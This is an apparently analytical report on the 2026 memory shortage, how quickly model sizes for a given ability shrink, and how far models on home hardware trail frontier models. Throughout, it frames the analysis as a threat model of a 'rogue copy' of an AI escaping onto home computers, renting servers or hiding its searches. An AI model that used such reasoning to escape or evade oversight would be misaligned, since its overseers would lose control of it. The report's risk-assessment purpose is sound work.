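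The big makers also deliberately limit how fast they add capacity because they remember earlier gluts, which is why IDC (2026) calls the supply "more controlled than constrained". The shortage is therefore partly a business decision, which the makers could reverse if a competitor began to take their customers.

Households have responded by buying less. PC shipments fell by a fifth in a year, according to Hale's *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (2026), and IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. Those who still buy often accept less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) describes PC and phone makers switching to smaller modules to save money. Micron has closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

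Top gaming cards have become more expensive too. A card like the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, which costs about $490 at the average DRAM price, up from $50 to $80 before the surge. That adds over $400 to the cost of making the card, though the price of graphics memory may differ from the average. Makers' and dealers' margins have probably raised the shop price further.

### When supply might recover

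SK Hynix gives the longest forecast. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year of the memory shortage and that the shortage would last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company repeated the 2030 date in October, by which time it had long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung expects 2027 to be worse than 2026 and the shortage to persist through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Intel's chief executive, whose company does not benefit from talking up memory prices, expects the shortage to last another two to three years (TechRadar, *RAM is getting pricier than ever, with DDR4 up 24%*).

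Memory makers benefit from forecasts of a long shortage, because customers who fear one will sign long contracts. But smaller companies that have to buy memory are pessimistic too. Chen Ching-wen, head of Team Group, which assembles memory kits for consumers, expects the shortage to get worse until the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* quotes Chen as saying that his company cannot get enough memory under its contracts and has to buy the rest on the open market, where prices differ from contract prices by 30 to 50%. Households buy from companies like Team Group, so the shortage will probably end later for them than for the big cloud companies.

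Others expect the memory shortage to ease from 2028. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, a Counterpoint report from March, names that year as the likely turning point because new factories will start increasing production. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who worry that record spending will lead to oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, even though the company was reporting record profits.

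New factory supply before 2031 will come mainly from plants that are already under way. A new plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS. SK Hynix's site at Yongin in South Korea could add supply from 2028, but Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, reports that the company may have only a sixth of its planned new capacity by then. Two other large Korean projects, at Gwangju and Jeolla, will need about a decade to come fully online. The makers also say that production is getting harder, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, lists increasingly complex manufacturing among the causes of slow capacity growth. New plants should therefore ease the shortage in 2028 and 2029, but most of the capacity that companies announced in 2026 will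 come too late to supply home computers by 2031.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT could bring prices down sooner. Counterpoint put its share of global DRAM revenue at 10%, up six percentage points in a year, and it sells the ordinary memory that home computers use. Burke and colleagues note that the US government is challenging its entry into the American market, but CXMT's sales elsewhere still leave more of the other makers' output for American buyers.

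A fall in AI spending would be the fastest way out of the shortage. If data centres take 70% of the world's memory, cutting their purchases by a fifth would free 14% of world output and increase the supply for everyone else by almost half, from 30% to 44%. Contracts would delay the effect, but they protect memory makers only as long as customers can pay. The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending.

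A slump of this kind would also give home hardware its best chance of catching up. Data centres would buy less memory just as households could afford more, and companies might train smaller models. As of December 2026, prices show little sign of such a slump. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise faster in the first quarter of 2027.

New technology could also change the calculation. Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory (the kind that stores files in phones and laptops) the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack would hold 512 GB and could be read at about 1,600 GB a second, while an HBM stack of that speed holds 48 GB. Five stacks of high-bandwidth flash would hold a model with 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter.

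The method suits weights because they do not change while a model runs. Flash wears out when it is rewritten often, so the working memory would still have to be DRAM. Flash also takes far longer than DRAM to begin each read, and a stack could draw up to 80 watts, which is more than a laptop can spare. Ma and Patterson propose the method for data centres and leave open how to design it for mobile devices. A version for home computers before 2031 is possible, but a manufacturer would have to be willing to sell it to households while data centres also wanted it.

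### What a private buyer can get

People willing to pay can already buy far more memory than most households own. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes several new machines with 128 GB: two small desktops, Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, and the RTX Spark laptops, which come from various makers. In these machines, as in Apple's computers, the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. The DGX Spark went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999, and RTX Spark laptops cost up to $6,000.

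These machines offer more memory per dollar than a gaming card. At those prices, $1,000 buys 32 GB in a DGX Spark and 21 GB in a top RTX Spark laptop, against 16 GB in an RTX 5090 at its launch price. The gaming card's price excludes the rest of the computer, so the difference is even bigger. However, the machines' shared memory is much slower, which limits how fast they can generate text with a large model.

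The memory shortage affects computers with 128 GB more than most. At the average DRAM price, that much memory costs about $1,950, almost a third of the price of a $6,000 laptop. Before the surge it would have cost $200 to $300. If prices fell back to that level, these machines could sell for well over $1,000 less, and many people who now buy an ordinary gaming laptop might buy one instead.

Buyers can also combine machines. Ackerman mentions PAIR, an Nvidia product that pools the computing power of several computers on a home network. Holding a model with 5 trillion parameters would take about 20 machines with 128 GB of memory each, which would cost $80,000 to $120,000. A criminal group or a small company could afford that, but an ordinary household could not.

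Home buyers can also buy old data-centre cards. Nvidia's V100 came out in 2017 with up to 32 GB, and at the eBay prices Puri used, one costs a few hundred dollars. If the H100, which came out in 2022 with 80 GB, follows the same schedule, it will cost about the same in 2031. Three things could delay that or make it matter less.

Owners will keep an H100 for as long as the rent exceeds the cost of running it, and a shortage of accelerators keeps the rent up. Many H100s also do not fit into a home computer, because they are modules for a special server board. Newer accelerators are even less suited to home computers. In the last quarter of 2025, nearly four-fifths of the spending that Epoch AI tracked went to the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in liquid-cooled racks.

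Data-center accelerators are also few compared with PCs. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that Nvidia sold about 4 million H100 and H200 accelerators from 2023 to 2025, while PC makers sell more than 200 million computers a year. Even if all of those accelerators ended up in homes, they would equal only about 2% of one year's PC sales. Retired cards could give hobbyists and criminals a lot of memory, but they will hardly change the hardware a rogue copy finds when it breaks into the computers in an average home.

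### What people own

The best public data on home computers come from Valve's monthly survey of the machines used by customers of Steam, its large online game store. TechRadar (2026) reports that in July 2026, 36% of these machines had 16 GB or more of graphics memory and 47% had 8 GB or less. The share with exactly 16 GB appears to have risen sharply, from 6.8% in August 2025 to 25.9% in July 2026, with the later figure reported in Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026).

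Much of the rise is probably not real. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that in 2026 Valve corrected errors in how its software reads graphics memory and, for computers with more than one graphics chip, began counting only the chip with the most memory. HotHardware suspects that the 16 GB group consists largely of computers whose graphics chip borrows ordinary memory, since the most common graphics card available with 16 GB had a share of only 2.4%, including its 8 GB version. The survey also shows a growing group with 64 GB of graphics memory. No gaming card has that much, so those computers must have shared memory or professional cards, or the software has misread them.

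A model can still use borrowed memory, though it runs more slowly. The survey therefore overstates how many people could fit a model of a given size by less than it overstates how many bought a good graphics card. The computer's ordinary memory is a safer measure. In August 2025, 41.88% of Steam users had 16 GB and about 36.5% had 32 GB, and Overclock3D's *32GB is quickly becoming the new standard for PC gamers* predicted that 32 GB would overtake 16 GB in early 2026. Early in 2026, 16 GB was still the most common size, at 40.24%, according to eTeknix.

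Steam users are gamers, who own better computers than most people. Ackerman writes that most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB of memory and that 32 GB is typical of higher-end gaming and creator laptops. 16 GB is a reasonable round estimate of the average for home computers in use in December 2026, though it may be too high.

This average changes slowly because people replace computers slowly. The replacement time follows from a simple ratio:

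replacement time = devices in use ÷ devices sold per year

People commonly keep a phone for three to four years and a PC for five to six. If sales fall by a fifth and the number of devices in use stays the same, people keep each device a quarter longer on average, so a PC that would have been replaced after five years is kept for more than six. High prices therefore slow the growth of memory in home devices in two ways, because new machines contain less of it and people keep old machines longer.

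### Three rates of growth to 2031

With a replacement time of about six years, the PCs in use in December 2031 will be roughly those sold from 2026 to 2031. About half of them will have been on sale before the end of 2028, when even the optimists expect memory to be scarce. The average in 2031 can therefore be estimated from the memory of two groups of machines:

| Rate | Typical PC sold 2026–2028 | Typical PC sold 2029–2031 | Average in use, end of 2031 | Five-year growth | Growth per year |
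|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | none | 0% |
| Middle | 16 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB | 1.5-fold | 8% |
| High | 32 GB | 64 GB | 48 GB | 3-fold | 25% |

Growth would be at the low rate if SK Hynix is right about 2030, because the big customers would renew their contracts and PC makers would keep economizing on memory. Average memory could even fall if new machines shipped with 8 GB, but it is unlikely to fall far, since many of the computers people discard in these years also have 8 GB or less.

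At the middle rate, prices stay high until 2028 and then fall quickly as new factories open. The old trend of 15% a year would be too slow to undo the price rise by the end of 2031. If a 64 GB kit still cost $1,350 at the end of 2028 and then got 15% cheaper every year, it would cost about $830 at the end of 2031, more than three times the $240 it cost in September 2025. To return to $240 by then, it would have to get 44% cheaper each year. Prices fall that fast only in a glut, so the middle rate assumes only one doubling in new machines after 2028.

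The high rate is close to the long-run growth of memory on graphics processors, which doubled every three years. To reach it, AI spending would have to fall sharply in 2027 or 2028, CXMT would have to grow rapidly, or both, and the 128 GB machines of 2026 would then have to become ordinary family computers. PC makers would also have to put 32 GB into typical machines, even though they are now cutting back. Even then, the 78-fold gap between today's largest models and a top gaming card would shrink only to 26-fold if the card's memory grew at the same rate.

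The middle rate is the most likely, and the low rate is more likely than the high one. The high rate requires the present shortage to ease within about a year, contrary to memory makers' forecasts and the contracts they have already signed, while the low rate requires only that it last as long as SK Hynix expects. Phones could recover somewhat faster than PCs after prices fall, because people replace them sooner, but they start with less memory and their makers can least afford to add more.

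## How fast a given ability fits into a smaller model

If the memory of the average home computer grows only 1.5-fold by the end of 2031, smaller models will have to close most of the gap. The number of parameters needed for a given score on standard tests has fallen about tenfold a year since 2023, but the number needed to store a given stock of facts has not measurably fallen. Most dangerous abilities take both skill and knowledge, so the number of parameters they need falls at a rate somewhere in between.

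### Four ways to save memory

Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on more and better text. Meta trained its first Llama models, released in February 2023, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that it had cleaned more carefully. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) largely credits such changes for newer models doing more with each parameter. Clean text helps partly because junk takes up some of the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies mixed with seven times as much junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address labels a page, raised that to half. Better data adds no computation when the model runs, but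 the developer has to prepare the text and train the small model on far more of it.

Distillation saves memory by training a small model to learn from a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of the computing used to train its teacher, so in this case distillation saved far more computing than memory. Xiao and colleagues found that most of the distilled or pruned models they checked (pruning removes parts of a network) were less capable per parameter than the originals. They suspect that developers had trained the small models too briefly. Distillation also requires someone to build the stronger model first.

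A small model can also make up for its size by writing out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. The table behind Epoch AI's estimate of the lag lists two models from Alibaba's Qwen team with about 33 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, scored 48. QwQ-32B's weights need no more memory than Qwen2.5 32B's, but it writes many more tokens per answer, which takes time and working memory. A small model can also learn to reason through distillation from a larger one. DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to train a Qwen model with 33 billion parameters, which then scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5 32B.

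Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantising their models to 8 bits per parameter lost no knowledge, while quantising to 4 bits cut the most they could hold from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. More 4-bit parameters fit in the same memory, which makes up for part of the loss. One gigabyte holds 0.5 billion parameters at 16 bits, 1 billion at 8 bits and 2 billion at 4 bits, so it can store up to 1 billion, 2 billion and 1.4 billion bits of knowledge respectively. Storing parameters at 8 bits therefore makes the best use of memory for facts, at least with the one quantisation method that Allen-Zhu and Li tried. A model that is not full to capacity may lose less at 4 bits.

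Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that quantising a finished model does more damage the more text the model was trained on. Developers therefore cannot get the full savings from both long training and quantisation. They can reduce the damage by preparing a model for low precision during training, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. But Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a parameter cannot take up less than one bit. Further quantisation can therefore shrink a model that already runs at 4 bits by at most another factor of four.

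### How fast sizes, prices and training costs have fallen

The best-known measurement of shrinking is the "Densing Law" of Xiao and colleagues. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. To estimate effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating a model's size to its errors. They used larger models to fit a second curve relating errors to test scores, then used both curves in reverse to convert a test score into a size.

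They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density available doubled every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025 covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is about elevenfold a year, which agrees well with Puri's finding that the size needed for a fixed average score fell about tenfold in a year.

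The law has three weaknesses as a guide to what home hardware will run. First, it follows the densest model at each date, so a single model tuned to the tests can raise the whole line, and Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers optimise for tests. Second, the densest models are small, so the law mainly describes small models reaching middling scores. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open-weight models of 2024 but not among the densest. Third, the reference models have at most 800 million parameters, so the effective size of any large model is an extrapolation.

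In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured prices instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on GPQA-Diamond and on competition mathematics. They had only 21 prices for a programming test, too few to rule out that its cost had stayed the same.

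Competition and cheaper chips explain part of this fall. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can run, so nobody can charge much above cost. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks most of this gain comes from distillation, because small models improve whenever their teacher models do.

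The rate also depended heavily on the level of ability. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This may be because the price of an ability falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, while easy savings remain. If so, a rate measured on new abilities will overstate how fast their price falls over five years.

The highest estimates are of how fast the computation needed for training falls. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend line through the models that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed falls about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of these lines, and 16-fold on the median line. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following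 year.

There are good objections to this method. Epoch AI notes that each line rests on a handful of models and that some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. If the first model to reach a score used computing wastefully, the line starts too high and falls too steeply. Later models may score well partly because developers tuned them for the tests. The method also counts only training, so it misses the large amount of computing that some reasoning models need for every answer. Epoch AI guesses that the true rate is about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, also found faster progress than earlier work, though its results were broadly consistent with that work.

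| Source | What falls for a fixed test score | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters | 11- to 12-fold |
| Puri | Parameters | about 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price, better algorithms only | about 3-fold |
| MIRI | Training computation | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training computation | about 10-fold |

### Why these rates are not interchangeable

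Parameters, prices and training costs are linked, but one can fall while another rises. Unlike the memory for the weights, the computation for training and answering also depends on the number of tokens, roughly as follows:

training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

computation per answer = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens written

Between Meta's first Llama models and Llama 3, the memory needed for similar performance fell while the training computation rose. The largest of the first Llama models had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion and does about as well on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. It needs an eighth of the memory, but by the formula its training took about a third more computation.

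A mixture-of-experts model can use less computation per answer without saving any memory. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token and found that an ordinary model of the same size stored about 1.3 times as much knowledge. To match the ordinary model's knowledge, the mixture-of-experts model would need about 1.3 times the memory, but it would read only about a ninth as many parameters per token. A cloud company would accept that tradeoff, but the extra memory makes the model harder to fit on a laptop.

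If a small model matches a large one by writing ten times as many tokens as it reasons, it saves memory, but the price of an answer may hardly change. This is one reason prices could fall more slowly than parameter counts.

Training computation matters most to people who want to build a dangerous model themselves, while price matters most to a rogue copy that has to rent servers. Whether a model fits on a home computer depends on how many parameters it has and their precision, so the Densing Law and Puri's result are the most relevant of these measurements, provided that test scores reflect real ability.

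### GPT-4 on a gaming card

GPT-4 shows how much the choice of test matters. Epoch AI lists the version of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has never confirmed. Within about a year, two much smaller models had caught up with it on at least one measure:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | GPQA-Diamond | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1,800 billion | 900 GB | 31% | 1,275 |
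| Phi 3 Medium (Microsoft) | April 2024 | 14 billion | 7 GB | 33% | 1,201 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | June 2024 | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 36% | 1,286 |

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Its ratings work like those of chess players:

share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

Phi 3 Medium, a model 129 times smaller than GPT-4, matched it on the science test after ten months. But GPT-4 led Phi 3 Medium by 74 points on LMArena, which means users would prefer GPT-4's answers about 60% of the time. Gemma 2 matched GPT-4's LMArena rating two months later, with twice as many parameters as Phi 3 Medium.

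The match on the science test is weak evidence. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25%, and luck can easily move a score by three points. Scores of 31% and 33% mainly show that neither model could do much of the test. Microsoft had also trained the Phi models heavily on synthetic text written to teach particular skills, which helps more with exam questions than with what users ask.

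User ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability, because most people ask questions that don't need a frontier model, and they reward a pleasant style. In the same table, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's o3-mini (set to reason at length) both have a rating of 1,363, but on GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 3 scored 43% and o3-mini 77%. A small model can therefore match a large one in user ratings and still be far behind on hard problems. Neither measure tests whether a model can work for days on a task that nobody has prepared for it, which is closer to what a rogue copy would have to do.

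Even the slower of the two comparisons, 67-fold in a year, is much faster than the Densing Law predicts. This may be partly because the 1.8 trillion figure is wrong, and is probably also because models of early 2023 used their parameters inefficiently. Xiao and colleagues put the density of the first Llama models below 0.1 and that of the best small models of 2024 at about 3. An inefficient model is easier to shrink than one whose developers have already used the improvements that raised density, so today's frontier models may not shrink as fast as GPT-4 did.

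### Where shrinking stops

A model can learn a skill such as long division with fewer parameters because one method works for any pair of numbers. Obscure facts like those in Li's questions can't be compressed this way. If a museum could plausibly have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, however capable the model is.

Several teams have measured how many such bits a parameter can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with random details such as a birth date, university and employer, and calculated the smallest number of bits that could record them all. They then trained models of different sizes until the models could store no more. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. The models could use this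 knowledge, for example to answer a question about somebody's birthday.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the extra precision was mostly wasted. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found a limit of only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The limit depends on what the model has to memorise and how it learns, but in all three experiments it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

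Tests of real models support this. Li compared the recall of obscure facts in 100 open-weight models with known release dates. If the Densing Law applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence, who rejected Li's size estimates for closed models, found that this result held when they compared models from the same company or family, when they removed the models Li had used to grade the questions, and when they changed the scoring.

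The Densing Law therefore cannot continue for every ability. If density went on doubling every 3.5 months for five years, it would rise about 145,000-fold, and a model with 5 trillion parameters would shrink to one with about 35 million. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could hold less than 9 megabytes of facts.

The limit on facts is a weak protection, though, because a small model can hold a lot. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters are enough for everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model takes 7 GB and fits on a 16 GB laptop. A model with 5 trillion parameters could hold up to 10 trillion bits of knowledge, which even perfect compression could not fit into less than 1,250 GB. No gaming card will hold all of that by 2031, but a criminal who wants to break into routers needs only the relevant knowledge, which may be a tiny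 part of the total.

Models can also look facts up instead of storing them. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues (2023) in which models could look up little-known facts that they failed to recall from memory. The 4.5 billion words of English Wikipedia take up about 27 GB as plain text, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Unlike the weights, a reference library can stay on disk until the model needs a page of it.

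Lookup works well for a date or a software manual. It works less well when the model doesn't know what to search for, or when a solution depends on connecting two facts that no document mentions together. Reading each page also takes time and working memory. Some practical knowledge, such as why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, may not be in any public text. A rogue copy that searches the web leaves a record with the search company. Lookup can probably replace most of a model's store of obscure facts, but not the broad knowledge that lets an expert see which facts matter.

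### A rate for the next five years

Skills have no known minimum model size comparable to the limit on facts, so the only guide is how long past improvements have lasted. Xiao and colleagues expect density to keep growing for a considerable time because companies invest so much in it, and to grow faster if models learn to do AI research. Byrnes is more sceptical. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten in total, excluding the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He attributes most other gains to better data and distillation, or to optimisations that eventually reach a ceiling.

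A comparison over seven years supports some of this caution. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, a small open project called nanochat spent $73 to train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes attributes about a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of about 100 means that costs fell by slightly less than half a year on average. This comparison concerns training costs and a very weak model, but it is one of the few that cover more than two or three years.

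Threefold a year is a reasonable middle estimate of how fast the model size needed for a given skill will shrink until 2031. It matches the part of the price decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, and it allows for the possibility that some of the tenfold rate on tests comes from tuning that doesn't carry over to real work. The slow estimate is twofold a year, close to the GPT-2 comparison. The fast estimate is nearly fivefold a year, which assumes that size shrinks tenfold a year for two more years and then threefold a year for three, a factor of 2,700 over the five years. The size needed for an ability that depends on rare facts, and on facts the model cannot look up, will shrink more slowly than any of these rates.

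## How far models on home hardware trail the best ones

By most test scores, a top gaming card can run models about as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 16 months earlier. The models an ordinary laptop can run are closer to two years behind, and small models in general store far fewer facts than large ones. The best open-weight models trail by only about three months, but they need more memory than almost any household has.

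### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes before a single top gaming card can run a model that matches the frontier. It worked out the largest model each card could hold at 4 bits per parameter, with room left for working memory and other software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the scores of the best open-weight models under the limit and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. Its estimate of the lag is the average time between the two lines.

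The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test), 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 months on LMArena's user ratings. The first three figures are not independent, because the index then included MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. On LMArena, the small models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

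For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, nearly matched the scores of OpenAI's o1 from seven months earlier. EXAONE's weights take up 16 GB, while o1 ran in a data centre. EXAONE scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, 82% on MMLU-Pro and 51 on the index, compared with 75%, 84% and 52 for o1 in December 2024.

Tuning to the tests, which Epoch AI warns about, may hide part of the lag on real work. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models of any size with closed ones on 17 tests. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The difference suggests that tuning may hide about four months of lag. If it hides as much for small models, Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months becomes 10 to 16.

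The size limits are also on the high side for agents, because they are calculated for a model that works with about 8,000 tokens of text at a time. Some reasoning models in 2025 already averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, which Epoch AI calculates would more than double the working memory needed. An RTX 5090 would then have room for a model with only about 25 billion parameters, although developers can compress working memory.

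### Months or years

Models that run on a gaming card trail the best models by about a year, according to scores published since Epoch AI's study, though some estimates are well below that and others above it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that models on personal hardware trail those in data centres by years.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow three more comparisons like the one between EXAONE and o1:

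| Small model | Released | ECI | Frontier model with a similar score | Released | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 11 months |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 15 to 16 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 12 to 13 months |

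These lags are approximate. The 90% range for Qwen 3.6, 142.1 to 148.1, matches frontier models from December 2024 to mid-2025, a lag of roughly 10 to 16 months.

Small models do better on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Gemma 4 31B had matched GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched it at medium effort. GPT-5 was then eight months old, but it does better when it reasons for longer, so the lag behind GPT-5 at full effort was longer than eight months.

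Alibaba's next small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, was a large improvement. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, within one point of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model 28 times its size (Willison, 2026). In June, the best open-weight models of any size had scored 44, GPT-5.5 had scored 55 and Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 27-billion-parameter model was therefore three points behind GPT-5.5, which had been at the frontier in April.

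Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparing models over time. Its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed Qwen 3.8 27B at 303 in November 2026 and the best small model, Nanbeige4.3-33B, at 306. On the same index, Claude Fable 5 reached 323 in June and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 337 at the start of September, according to machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If the frontier had risen at the same pace before June, it would have passed 303 in about February, which would put Qwen 3.8 27B about six months behind in August.

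By December that lag had grown to about ten months, because the frontier score had risen to 368 and small models had hardly improved. A German edition of the list, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, put the newer Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini at 300, about level with the best small models of the autumn. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so their main advantage is speed. The lag shrinks whenever a good small model comes out and then grows until the next one.

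These figures are all for a top gaming card. A laptop with 16 GB, about the average for home computers, needs a smaller model. One of the best is K2 Horizon 7B, which takes 3.5 GB at 4 bits and scored 263 in November, about the same as Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. On the ECI, Qwen 3.6 is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, so the laptop was about 20 months behind the best models.

Brundage's claim is therefore too strong for a gaming card but roughly right for the computers most people own. It is easier to defend if it also covers unreleased models, because laboratories may have used them to reach the same scores earlier, as Raschka notes. That would lengthen every lag given here.

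The frontier is also moving faster. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. A home model one year behind therefore trails by more than twice as many points as it used to, which favours defenders who have access to the best models.

### Long tasks, broad knowledge and hacking

Small models are closest to the frontier on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. By April 2026, they had overtaken at least the weaker settings of GPT-5, a leading model from the previous summer. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' agentic index, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort.

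Models that run on home hardware were still well behind the leading models of 2026. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. In April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was 13.5 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. If the relation still held, GPT-5.4 Pro could manage tasks six or seven times as long. A rogue copy of a model has to keep working for weeks, so this difference in task length probably matters more than a few points on an exam.

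The gap in knowledge is much wider. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both settings. Extra reasoning does not close this gap. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, which suggests that size explains part of the gap and OpenAI's training or its handling of uncertain answers explains the rest.

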